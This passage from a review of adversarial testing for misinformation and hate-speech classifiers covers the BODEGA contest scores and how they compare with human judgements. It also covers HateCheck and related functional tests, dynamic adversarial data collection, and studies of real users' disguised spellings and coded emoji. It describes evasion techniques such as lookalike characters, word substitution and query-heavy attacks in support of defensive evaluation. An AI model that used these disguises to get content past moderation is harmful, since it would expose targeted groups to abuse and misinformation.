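| BERT-ATTACK (reference) | Words | 0.43 |
| MMU_NLP | Characters and words | 0.38 |
| SINAI | Characters | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug (reference) | Characters | 0.27 |

By this measure, attacks became much stronger in a year. The best score against BERT on the rumour threads rose from 0.20 in the 2023 study to 0.65. The best attacks also needed many queries. TextTrojaners averaged 15,458 queries per rumour thread when attacking the adversarially trained RoBERTa, and OpenFact did not report how many it made.

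Training on altered texts gave RoBERTa little protection against the new attacks. BERT-ATTACK, which was used in that training, scored 0.20 against RoBERTa on propaganda, compared with 0.43 against BERT. OpenFact, one of the new attacks, scored 0.62 against RoBERTa and 0.68 against BERT, and it still changed RoBERTa's decision on 93% of the sentences. The organisers did not test RoBERTa without this training, so it is unclear how much of the difference in scores came from the training and how much from the model.

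### How people ranked the same attacks

The organisers then had annotators check whether the altered texts had kept their meaning. The organisers chose the fact-checking task and the adversarially trained classifier, where they expected automatic scoring to work least well, and randomly picked 100 successful texts from each team. Annotators saw each text next to its original, with differences highlighted, and decided whether the edit had kept the meaning, changed it or produced nonsense.

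The table shows each team's results for this task and classifier. The last column is the share of the classifier's decisions that the team changed, multiplied by the share of its successful texts that kept their meaning.

| Team | BODEGA score | Decisions changed | Meaning kept, according to people | Decision changed and meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
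| OpenFact | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

TextTrojaners had the highest automatic score and the lowest human one, while SINAI had the lowest automatic score and the highest human one. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse. If d is the difference between a team's two ranks and n is the number of teams, then

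rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The six teams' ranks differ by 5, 3, 0, 0, 3 and 5 places, so Σd² is 68 and the correlation is

1 − (6 × 68) / (6 × 35) ≈ −0.94.

The correlation and the last column of the table are new calculations from the organisers' figures. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation this strong in either direction would occur in only 12 of the 720 possible orders, or 1.7%.

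MMU_NLP ranks first, at about 65%, when only texts that both changed the classifier's decision and kept their meaning are counted. Its lead over TurQUaz, at 62%, means little because TurQUaz's score has a margin of error of nearly ten points with 100 texts. Both teams are far ahead of the two at the top of the leaderboard. The organisers had the figures to rank teams this way, at least for the one task that people checked.

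### Why the automatic score went wrong

BLEURT was meant to penalise texts whose meaning had changed, but it barely distinguished them from texts that kept their meaning. It gave TextTrojaners' texts an average similarity of 0.84, though people accepted only 7% of them. MMU_NLP's texts averaged 0.78, and people accepted 96%. Across the six teams, the rank correlation between BLEURT's averages and the human judgements was 0.09, which is almost no relationship.

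Because meaning similarity carried so little information, confusion largely decided the ranking. Four teams changed every decision, and three of those four kept the meaning in at most 14% of their texts. In fact-checking, an attack can easily change the decision by changing the meaning. Suppose a claim gives 1990 as the year a bridge opened, and the evidence supports it. If an attack changes the year in the claim to 1991, a good classifier will switch from "supported" to "refuted". Confusion is then 1, and the character similarity is close to 1 because only one digit has changed. The attack can therefore get a high BODEGA score although the classifier made no mistake.

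The organisers found changes of this kind in OpenFact's texts, where key details such as times and places were often different. The team had little reason to avoid them. Its paper, *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), states that the aim was to maximise the BODEGA score, the only measure that counted for the leaderboard.

TextTrojaners' members later examined their poor result in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025). They report that people judged 63% of the team's texts to have changed meaning and 30% to be nonsense. They suspect that their language model often suggested words that fitted the sentence but differed in meaning from the originals, including opposites, and that deleting words caused much of the nonsense.

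SINAI's 99% also needs qualification. The team replaced letters with similar-looking characters, which keeps the meaning, but the organisers point out that real readers might distrust a post with oddly shaped letters, an effect they did not measure. The attack also changed only 10% of the adversarially trained classifier's decisions on rumour threads and 18% on the COVID-19 tweets.

### How far to trust the human ranking

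A sample of 100 texts per team leaves some uncertainty, but not enough to explain a gap between 7% and 99%. Agreement between annotators is a bigger concern, because the first two annotators of each text had a kappa of only 0.52. One of them was always a contest participant and the other an organiser, and a third annotator settled their disagreements. A stricter or more lenient group of annotators might have changed the results in the middle of the table, particularly for TurQUaz, which split words with spaces and so produced many texts that annotators called nonsense.

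The annotators judged whether each altered text kept its original meaning, but did not check whether its label was still correct. Some of the texts they rejected may still contain a claim that the evidence refutes, so the true share of valid examples could be higher than 7% for TextTrojaners and 11% for OpenFact.

The main limitation is that people checked only one of the five domains. Changing a name or a date often changes whether a claim is true but rarely changes the slant of a long news article. The 2023 study gives some idea of how much this matters. Przybyła and colleagues examined the 20 highest-scoring texts for each task, all from BERT-ATTACK's attack on the BiLSTM, and counted those whose meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply.

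| Task | Meaning changed substantially |
|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0 of 20 |
| Biased news | 1 of 20 |
| Fact-checking | 5 of 20 |
| Rumours | 8 of 20 |

They took the overall result, 82.5% of texts still usable, as confirmation that the score worked. But that figure covers only the best 20 of about 400 texts in each task, and two in five of the rumour threads still failed. The automatic ranking may therefore be about right for news and propaganda, although nobody has checked the contest's texts for those tasks. It probably isn't right for rumours, the task most like ordinary social media.

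TaeBench's filters made mistakes, but they included judges that checked for toxicity. BODEGA has no equivalent check on whether an altered claim is still false.

### Later results with a limit on queries

In 2025, Fazla and colleagues used BODEGA to test a revised version of the TextTrojaners attack. They report a success rate above 99%, but their count of 6,503 successes is 97% of the 6,693 texts. The scores in their results table average 0.71 over the 15 combinations, the same as in the contest. They say the attack preserves the similarity of the texts, which is true by the automatic measures, but they also repeat the human figure of 7%.

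*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) made the test more realistic by allowing only 50 queries per text. This limit is based on the paper's estimate that social networks let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. The table compares the best scores against BERT under this limit with those from the 2023 study and the 2024 contest, neither of which had a limit.

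| Task | Average length | 2023, no limit | 2024 contest, no limit | 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Fact-checking | 41 words | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Rumours | 320 words | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Biased news | 709 words | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.26 |

BERT-ATTACK scored 0.60 on the news articles in 2023, but with only 50 queries it scored 0.00 because it used them all without changing any decisions. The researchers designed a new attack for this limit that used language models to rephrase the texts, but it also scored far below the contest's winners. The contest scores therefore apply to attackers with far more attempts than most users would get, and even the attacker limited to 50 queries could still see the classifier's confidence.

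The ranking of attacks also depends on how many queries are allowed per text. The new attack scored best with limits of 10, 50 and 100, but at 250 the tested version of TextTrojaners' attack began to show an advantage. Readers would not see this change if a benchmark reported a single score without a query limit.

Two annotators also compared the new attack's texts with those of the best older attack for each classifier and task. When they had a clear preference, they judged that the new attack kept the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show how many texts kept their meaning, because the better of two altered texts can still differ in meaning from the original.

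The query-limit paper appeared at a conference in November 2025, and Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Final article published at EMNLP 2025* (2025) calls it the research project's final result. CheckThat! has also moved on to other problems. Its 2026 contests were about finding the sources of scientific claims, checking claims that involve numbers and dates, and writing complete fact-checking articles (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, 2026). None tested classifiers on altered texts.

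### Tests in which the right answer changes

Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, changed the facts in a text and checked whether the classifier's output changed. This is nearly the opposite of trying to disguise a text without changing its label. In two of their three tests, they looked for texts where the correct label had changed but the classifier's decision had not, or, in the notation used earlier, h(x′) ≠ h(x) but f(x′) = f(x).

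In the first test, a program negated sentences, for example by changing "is" to "is not", and the classifier was supposed to reverse its decision. In the second, Flores and Hao took true statements about American politicians and swapped each name for that of a random member of the other party. They checked by hand that a swap would make the statement false, so the classifier was supposed to call it fake. The third test, which was closer to an ordinary attack, removed intensifying adverbs such as "totally" from fake statements, which should not change the label.

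The tests used BERT classifiers trained on two datasets: the PolitiFact statements in LIAR and a set of 2016 US election news articles hosted by the data science website Kaggle.

| | LIAR | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered texts | 57.5% | 98.8% |
| Decisions changed after negation (ideally 100%) | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Decisions changed after swapping names | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Decisions changed after removing adverbs (ideally 0%) | 0.0% | 0.9% |

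The Kaggle classifier was almost perfect on ordinary test articles, yet negating their sentences changed its decision on only about three in a thousand. It had evidently learned to recognise something other than whether the statements were true, perhaps the style or vocabulary of particular publishers. The LIAR classifier changed its decision more often, but its accuracy was only 57.5% on a choice between two labels, so it had also learned little about truth.

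Both classifiers passed the adverb test, but Flores and Hao recognise that a program that ignored every edit would pass it too. The same program would be impossible to attack successfully in BODEGA, because its confusion score would always be 0. A perfect fact-checker would pass all three of Flores and Hao's tests but look highly vulnerable in BODEGA whenever an attack changed the truth of a claim.

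Flores and Hao's test set is much cruder than BODEGA. The negation program misses some sentences, and negating one sentence in a false article doesn't necessarily make the article true. Some of the altered headlines report what a politician said, so judging them requires knowing whether the politician said it. Flores and Hao don't state how many texts each test used, so it's hard to tell how precise the percentages are. These flaws could explain why a good classifier would score below 100% on negation, but not why one with 98.8% accuracy would stay at 0.3%.

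## What do test sets written by people reveal?

Programs produced nearly all the altered texts discussed so far, and the original label often no longer fit the result. People can also write difficult texts. For a functional test, experts write a small set of texts to check one ability, such as telling a quoted insult from a direct one. In dynamic collection, annotators write texts that fool the current model, researchers retrain the model on them, and the annotators try to fool the new version. Most of these texts have no seed, so they are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, but each has the label its writer intended.

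### HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where testers give a program chosen inputs and check each output. To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems punish people who quote abuse to condemn it, so the researchers included tests for that.

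This produced a list of 59 abilities. The researchers dropped those that involve images, other languages or the surrounding conversation, and those where people disagree about the right answer, such as humour. Of the 29 abilities left, 18 concern kinds of hateful text and 11 concern harmless text that resembles it. The researchers wrote each harmless text as a contrast to a hateful one, with as few changes as possible. For example, they paired "I love immigrants" with "I hate immigrants". The harmless texts serve as controls, because a classifier that reacts only to the word "immigrants" must get one of the two wrong.

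Most of the texts came from 460 templates, sentences with a gap for the name of a group or a slur. The researchers filled the gaps with seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people, and wrote another 406 sentences individually, for a total of 3,901 texts. Five annotators labelled each text, and at least four agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the texts. The researchers removed the other 22, along with everything from the same templates, which left 3,728 texts, 69% of them hateful.

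They tested four classifiers in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were BERT models, one trained on Davidson and colleagues' dataset of tweets and the other on Founta and colleagues'. The others were Perspective, whose score for attacks on identity they used, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service. The table shows the percentage of texts that each classified correctly in some of the tests.

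| Type of text | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open expressions of hatred | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Swapped letters | Hateful | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Digits or symbols for letters | Hateful | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
| Negated hate | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
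| Slurs reclaimed by the targeted group | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| All hateful texts | Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless texts | Harmless | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

A program that flagged every text would be right 69% of the time. Both BERT models did worse, with 63% and 60%, and Perspective did only somewhat better, with 77%. Perspective recognised nearly all openly hateful sentences but also flagged 96% of sentences that negated hate, such as "No immigrant deserves to die". SiftNinja's high scores on harmless texts mean little, because it flagged hardly any texts at all.

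Because the templates repeat the same sentences for each group, they also show which groups a classifier protects least, which an overall accuracy figure would not. The BERT model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets correctly classified 35% of the template texts about women and 69% to 74% of the same texts about each of the other six groups.

### Emoji and other languages

Emoji can make a neutral sentence hateful. "My new manager is a woman" is neutral, but adding a disgusted face makes it hostile. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced HatemojiCheck to test whether classifiers detect hate expressed with emoji. It has 3,930 short English texts covering seven uses of emoji, such as replacing a threatening verb or adding a smiling face to a hateful sentence. Nearly half the texts are close variants of the others. In some variants, the writers replaced the emoji with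 words, so researchers can see whether a classifier misses the emoji or would have missed the sentence anyway. Kirk and colleagues found serious weaknesses in Perspective and in models trained on academic datasets.

HateCheck covers only English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended it to ten more languages, including Arabic and Spanish, with 36,582 texts. Native speakers adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally, because idioms and insults rarely have exact equivalents. Annotators disagreed with the intended labels more often than they had for the English texts. The language experts attributed most of the disagreements to annotators not following the guidelines, so the researchers kept every text but marked the disputed ones.

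They then trained one multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese datasets. Its macro F1 was 84.7% on ordinary Spanish test tweets but 69.5% on the Spanish functional tests. Its best result on the functional tests was in Mandarin (71.5%), although it was not trained on any labelled Mandarin posts, and its worst was in Hindi (58.1%). It again did poorly on negated hate, classifying between 10% (Hindi) and 44% (Mandarin) of these texts correctly.

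*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent scores for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models translated 655 templates into each language, and native speakers corrected the results. Three native speakers then labelled each of 16,415 finished texts. The researchers kept 13,579 texts that all three gave the intended label and none found unnatural. The table gives F1 scores in percent, without extra training, for some of the models they tested.

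| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemini | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
| Gemma | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 77.3 |
| Llama 8B | 65.1 | 59.5 | 69.1 | 72.4 |

The original results tables don't show whether F1 was calculated for the hateful texts alone or averaged over both labels. About two thirds of the texts are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 80% on the hateful texts and 40% averaged over both labels. A score of 77% could therefore be poor or decent, depending on which F1 was used. The ranking of the models is easier to trust than their exact scores.

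The models still did worst on text condemning hate speech, though they handled open threats and slurs well. Ng and colleagues trained nine open models further on ordinary hate speech datasets, which raised many of the scores for condemnations, but several models still misclassified more than half of them. Those datasets contain plenty of open abuse but few examples of people arguing against it.

### Build it, break it, fix it

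Experts who write functional tests have to guess where classifiers will fail. Dynamic collection lets annotators find out by trying. In an early version, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, worked in four steps:

1. They trained BERT to recognise offensive comments, using Jigsaw's 2018 Wikipedia data.
2. They asked crowd workers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the model judged safe. Workers could earn five points in a session and had two tries for each.
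3. They added 1,000 of these messages to the training data and trained a new model.
4. They asked workers to fool both the new model and the original one, and repeated the process until they had three rounds.

The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. For comparison, the researchers had workers write 3,000 offensive messages without trying to get past a model. About 18% of those contained profanity, against 1% to 3% of the messages in each adversarial round. Workers who had to get past the model used more negation and figurative language.

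The table compares the original model with two retrained ones. Each retrained model was trained on the Wikipedia comments, one of the two collections, and harmless small talk. The figures are F1 scores on offensive texts, in percent.

| Test texts | Original model | Trained on ordinary messages | Trained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
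| Adversarial messages | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

Adversarial training helped most on adversarial messages, as expected, but lowered the score on Wikipedia comments by about five points. The model raised more false alarms on those comments, with precision falling from 85% to 71% while recall rose from 82% to 86%. Workers had written only offensive messages, and the small talk used as harmless text was easy to recognise, so training did little to discourage the model from flagging harmless text.

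Dinan and colleagues then showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply. The average score against the best model rose again, to 2.89 points, because some replies are offensive only in context. When one speaker said they loved to read, a worker answered, "reading the menu doesnt count". A model given the conversation reached an F1 of 66% on such replies, compared with 59% for the same design without it.

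### Four rounds of hate speech

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran a larger project that included the missing harmless texts. They trained their first model, a version of RoBERTa, on 468,928 texts from 11 existing datasets. Twenty trained annotators then wrote 41,255 texts, both hateful and harmless, over four rounds. From the second round on, annotators also rewrote each text just enough to reverse its label, for example by changing the target from a minority to "the local council". Other annotators checked the labels, and experts settled disputes.

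| Round | Texts | All texts that fooled the model | Hateful texts that did | Harmless texts that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

(The paper's discussion swaps the hateful and harmless figures for the first and last rounds, but only the version in the table fits the number of texts of each kind.)

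The falling rates may understate how much the models improved, because the annotators were also getting better at their job. But half the texts in every round after the first were reversed texts, which annotators wrote without seeing the model's prediction, and this change may explain some of the drop between the first and second rounds. Between the second and fourth rounds, the model improved only on harmless texts. It missed slightly more of the hateful ones, partly because annotators had moved from open insults to subtler hostility, which the models misclassified more often.

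Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last, which did about equally well on hateful and harmless texts. However, the two collections are not fully independent. In the second round, Vidgen and colleagues gave annotators a list of known weaknesses that overlaps with the abilities HateCheck tests, and 21 of the resulting texts match HateCheck texts except for capitalization and punctuation.

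The final model passes nearly all of HateCheck, but its results on other datasets are less impressive. Zhang and colleagues compared this model, LFTW-RoBERTa, with three other detectors before building PersonaHate. Its F1 scores on four datasets averaged 75%, second to Cardiff-RoBERTa's 79%. One of the four datasets, Davidson and colleagues' tweets, was already in LFTW-RoBERTa's training data. Further training on PersonaHate raised its average to 78%.

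Kirk and colleagues continued Vidgen and colleagues' process with three more rounds in which every text had to contain an emoji. They collected 5,912 texts, half of them reversed versions of the others. They chose each new model partly for its results on the earlier texts, so that training on emoji would not make it worse at handling words. The final models did much better on emoji without losing accuracy on plain text.

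### Hostility without slurs or threats

Some hostile posts break no explicit rule. The writer appeals to a shared value, such as public safety, and leads readers to conclude that a group is dangerous. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested whether classifiers recognise such posts. They took hateful posts from six existing datasets and had language models turn each one into a calm argument for the same conclusion. Trained annotators checked the results and approved 4,745. The researchers also generated two vaguer versions of every argument, one that refers to the group in code and one that also disguises the hostility. Although language models wrote these texts, the collection isolates one ability, as a functional test does.

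The table shows the percentage of texts that the models labelled hateful. The last column shows the percentage of a sample of 500 texts in which most human annotators could find the hostile conclusion.

| Version | Average of 12 models | GPT-5 mini | Llama Guard 3 1B | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 76.8 | 91.6 | 71.2 | – |
| Calm argument | 43.5 | 70.4 | 16.5 | 85.0 |
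| Coded group | 32.9 | 49.4 | 5.2 | 76.0 |
| Disguised hostility | 21.2 | 49.8 | 0.6 | 64.0 |

Labelling problems explain only part of the decline. People couldn't find the hostility in 36% of the vaguest texts, but the models also missed many of the 64% that people did recognise. The average model flagged 21.2% of the vaguest texts, so it caught at most a third of the ones people recognised. GPT-5 mini caught at most 78%.

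Su and colleagues argue that the models fail because they don't reconstruct the missing steps of the argument. When the researchers added the unstated premise to the vaguest texts, detection by Qwen3-4B, a small language model, rose from 23% to 92%. But the premise is a plain statement, such as that the group harms the community. The experiment therefore shows that the model recognises openly stated hostility, which was already clear from the original posts.

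The scores also cover only hateful texts, with no benign controls. This is a serious gap because the models did worst on politics and social class, where the texts most resemble legitimate debate. Su and colleagues created non-hostile counterparts for a human check, in which people agreed with the intended labels on about 86% of a balanced sample. A published false positive rate on non-hostile texts like these would make the detection rates much easier to interpret.

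Whether a classifier should have flagged a post also depends on the platform's rules. Failing to flag a calm argument for excluding a group is a mistake if the platform bans all calls for exclusion, but not if it bans only slurs, threats and open insults.

### Objections and replies

HateCheck's sentences don't look like real posts. They average nine words, state one thing plainly and differ from neighbouring sentences only in the group they name. The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested did far better on HateCheck than on one day of ordinary tweets, though partly because so few of those tweets were hateful. Röttger and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend using the tests alongside real posts. Still, classifiers should get such simple sentences right, and their errors are easy to identify. If a classifier flags "No immigrant deserves to die" as hateful, a reader can tell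 that it is wrong without knowing the context.

Templates also make the tests less precise than they appear. Many of the tests have 140 texts, which is consistent with 20 sentences, each repeated for seven groups. If a classifier treats all seven versions alike, the test effectively has only 20 independent texts, and the margin of error around a score of 80% is about 18 percentage points instead of seven. Vidgen and colleagues banned templates after their second round because models quickly learned to classify them.

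A good score on a functional test shows only that one weakness is absent. Röttger and colleagues say so themselves, and LFTW-RoBERTa's middling results on other datasets support them. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, add that experts tend to write about problems their field already studies. They consider such tests useful for diagnosing known failures but unsuitable for setting a field's priorities. HateCheck's interviews partly address this problem, since most interviewees had no technical background and knew the failures from experience.

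Bowman and Dahl mainly criticize data that people collect to fool a particular model. Suppose two classifiers each misjudge 100 of 1,000 posts, and 20 of those posts fool both. On a test made from the first classifier's 100 mistakes, the first scores 0% and the second 80%, although they are equally accurate. Developers can then climb the ranking by building a classifier that makes different mistakes rather than fewer. The test also leaves out the posts that the first classifier judged correctly, so it can't detect whether a later one does worse on them. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) addresses the same concern.

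In Dinan and colleagues' results, for example, the second-round model had an F1 of zero on the third-round messages, while the weaker first-round model had 32%. The second-round model scored zero because workers had submitted only messages that fooled it.

Vidgen and colleagues largely avoided this by keeping the texts that failed to fool the model, which were the majority after the first round. On the third round's test texts, the model that writers had tried to fool had a macro F1 of 77%, compared with 76% for the model trained next. Their collection is therefore a fairer test than Dinan and colleagues', though less purely adversarial.

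The objection is also weaker for moderation than for the general language tasks Bowman and Dahl discuss. They want to measure whether a model understands ordinary language, and deliberately hard examples distort that measurement. On a social network, some users keep rewording posts until one gets through, so texts written this way resemble part of what the classifier will face. But those users attack the platform's current classifier, while a fixed test set records attacks on an older one. Bowman and Dahl suggest a better arrangement, with periodic competitions in which people attack several systems and the organisers compare how hard each is to fool, and an ordinary benchmark for use between competitions.

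### What human writing costs

Vidgen et al. and Röttger et al. both paid annotators £16 an hour, but neither paper gives a total cost. As a rough guide, Bowman and Dahl estimate that it takes at least 45 seconds to label a text and a minute to write one, and calculate that 500,000 texts with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, or a little more than $2 per text. At 45 seconds per label, five labels for each HateCheck text would cost about £1, or £3,900 for the whole set, excluding the interviews, writing and training. This could be too high, since nine-word sentences may take less time to judge.

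Machine-written texts are far cheaper. PersonaHate's fees come to about 15 cents per thousand texts, not counting the computing time. Becker and colleagues budgeted $15 for the language model that labelled their new collection, which is less than a tenth of a cent per text. The model's labels matched human ones on 88% of a sample of 900. No comparable price exists for TaeBench, but having three people label each of its 264,672 texts would cost about £159,000 at the rates above.

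Adversarial texts cost more to collect than ordinary ones because someone has to confirm that the model was wrong and the writer right. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which applied the method to judging whether one sentence follows from another, acknowledges that ordinary collection is probably cheaper. But it argues that a model learns more from each adversarial text, and that annotators work harder when they are trying to fool a model.

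Ng and colleagues tried to save money by having a language model write 19,802 additional test texts in the four Southeast Asian languages. People checked only 400 of them, compared with 16,415 of the template texts. Ng and colleagues reported that 72% met every quality requirement, including a match with the intended ability. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average scores for the match, which ranged from 0.47 for Indonesian to 0.70 for Thai. A score of 1 would mean that every text tested the intended ability. Such texts may still be useful for an overall score, but they don't reliably show which ability a classifier lacks.

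## Do the collections keep up with users and with newer models?

Attack programs and paid writers produced nearly all the test texts described so far. A classifier could classify all of them correctly and still misclassify what users post, because users may disguise their posts differently or may have changed tactics since researchers built the collection. Texts that BERT misclassified may also be easy for a newer language model.

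### The spellings people use

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, checked whether the misspellings that attack programs generate appear in real comments. They ran several programs on more than 3,000 offensive words and searched for the resulting misspellings in 34 million comments from news sites. They also ran the programs on the top five offensive words and counted a spelling as real if at least 50 Reddit users had written it.

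| Program | Spellings found in news comments | Spellings found on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 7.1% | 51.6% (126 of 244) |
| DeepWordBug | 0.27% | 0% (0 of 31) |
| VIPER | 0.13% | 3.2% (1 of 31) |
| ANTHRO | 55.7% | 82.4% (266 of 323) |

VIPER replaces letters with accented or similar-looking ones. ANTHRO, the researchers' own program, leads partly because it only suggests spellings that somebody has already written. The low figures for the other programs are more informative, although the Reddit column covers only five words.

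People often alter words in ways that these programs don't, such as capitalising part of a word to bring out a second meaning ("democRATs"), adding hyphens, repeating letters, or spelling a word as it sounds ("republikan"). Many of these spellings sound like the original word, and ANTHRO uses this to find them. It starts from Soundex, an old method of indexing surnames that keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so that "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues adapted it to read "0" as "o" and to keep more of the opening letters. ANTHRO groups words that have the same code, then keeps those within a few character edits of the target word. It extracted over 600,000 spellings from 18 million sentences.

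The difference matters because some unnatural disguises are easy to undo. Against a BERT classifier of toxic comments, DeepWordBug succeeded 56% of the time and TextBugger 76%. After Le and colleagues added a step that converts accented letters and lookalike characters to plain ones, DeepWordBug's success rate fell to 4%, while TextBugger's was 78%. A benchmark of such DeepWordBug texts would mostly test whether a classifier has this cleaning step, and the step doesn't correct misspellings like "republikan".

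Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, turned ANTHRO's spellings into a test set. They took toxic comments from Civil Comments, used BERT to find the word that most affected each comment's score, and replaced it with a spelling that people had used. Crowd workers then compared each altered sentence with the original and accepted 1,339 of 2,120. The workers accepted 89% of the spellings that used capitals to add a second meaning, the highest rate for any type, but rejected more than 30% of those with missing letters or special characters.

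At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged 81% of the original sentences and 67% of the altered ones. BERT flagged only 56% of the altered ones. Spelling correctors would help, but not enough, since the four tested restored the original word in 58% to 76% of cases.

These sentences are only partly real because the researchers put one person's spelling into another person's comment. They are also all toxic, so the set has no benign controls. Ye and colleagues did not select the altered sentences for fooling a particular classifier, which avoids the unfairness of testing a model only on its own mistakes. It also means that many of the sentences are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, a distinction also made in *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a searchable database of such spellings.

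### Codes that replace whole words

Some users write in code without misspelling anything. For *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (VOX-Pol, 2025), Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe manually collected and sorted comments on one TikTok video reporting on Elon Musk's speech at President Trump's inauguration. They found emoji, numbers and symbols that stood for far-right ideas or ethnic groups. Some users explained to others how to use the codes correctly.

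Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe chose a video that was likely to attract such comments and gave no figures for how common the codes were, so their study can't show how much coded language TikTok contains. They could also see only the comments that were still online. But they found a kind of disguise that the spelling collections leave out. A spelling corrector can't help when a food emoji stands for an ethnic group, and most people who post that emoji are talking about food. A fair test would therefore need examples of both uses, with enough of the conversation to tell them apart.

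### Old attacks stop working

In 2022, Ye and colleagues retested Perspective on four altered sentences that had fooled it in earlier research. In one, published in 2017, changing "idiot" to "idiiot" had lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.20, but the altered sentence now scored 0.88. The other three scored 0.55, 0.74 and 0.86, so a threshold of 0.5 would have caught all four.

Four sentences are too few to estimate how quickly attacks go out of date, and the scores don't show whether Jigsaw had trained on the published attacks or had built a better model. But Perspective would have scored perfectly on a benchmark made of these old attacks in the same year that human spellings cut its detection rate by 14 percentage points. Dynamic collection can slow this ageing by adding new texts in each round, but it needs continued funding.

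### Learning one disguise after another

Developers can retrain a classifier whenever a new disguise appears, but the classifier may then get worse at recognising the old ones. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, built a dataset called DynEscape to study this. It contains about 38,000 altered comments, divided equally among nine types of disguise:

- Six types change characters, by inserting symbols, repeating letters, swapping them, removing them, replacing them with lookalikes, or masking them with asterisks.
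- One replaces words or phrases with abbreviations or slang.
- Two leave the comment itself alone and add either distracting words or an introduction that makes the writer sound like an authority.

The team started with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments from Jigsaw's Wikipedia data and altered both kinds, so a classifier can't do well by treating every strange spelling as abuse. Three master's students rated how well 450 of the altered texts kept their original meaning, and the average rating was 0.88 out of 1. The ratings did not measure whether each text's label was still correct.

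Perspective averaged 65% accuracy on the disguised texts and about 87% on ordinary ones. OpenAI's moderation service averaged 63% and about 84%, although the authoritative introductions hardly affected it. A typical disguise probably lowers accuracy by less than this, because Kang and colleagues kept only texts that had got past other detectors.

The researchers then trained BERT classifiers on the disguises. A classifier trained on one type did well on that type but often did no better than guessing on the others. The table shows average accuracy across the nine types for classifiers trained on all of them.

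| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All nine types together | 85.9% |
| One type after another | 78.3% |
| One after another, with the best existing method against forgetting | 81.0% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without a language model's explanations | 82.0% |

Training on one type of disguise after another lowered accuracy by almost eight percentage points, because each new round of training changes the same parameters the network used for earlier disguises. Final accuracy also depended on the order of training, ranging from 74% to 80% across four orders.

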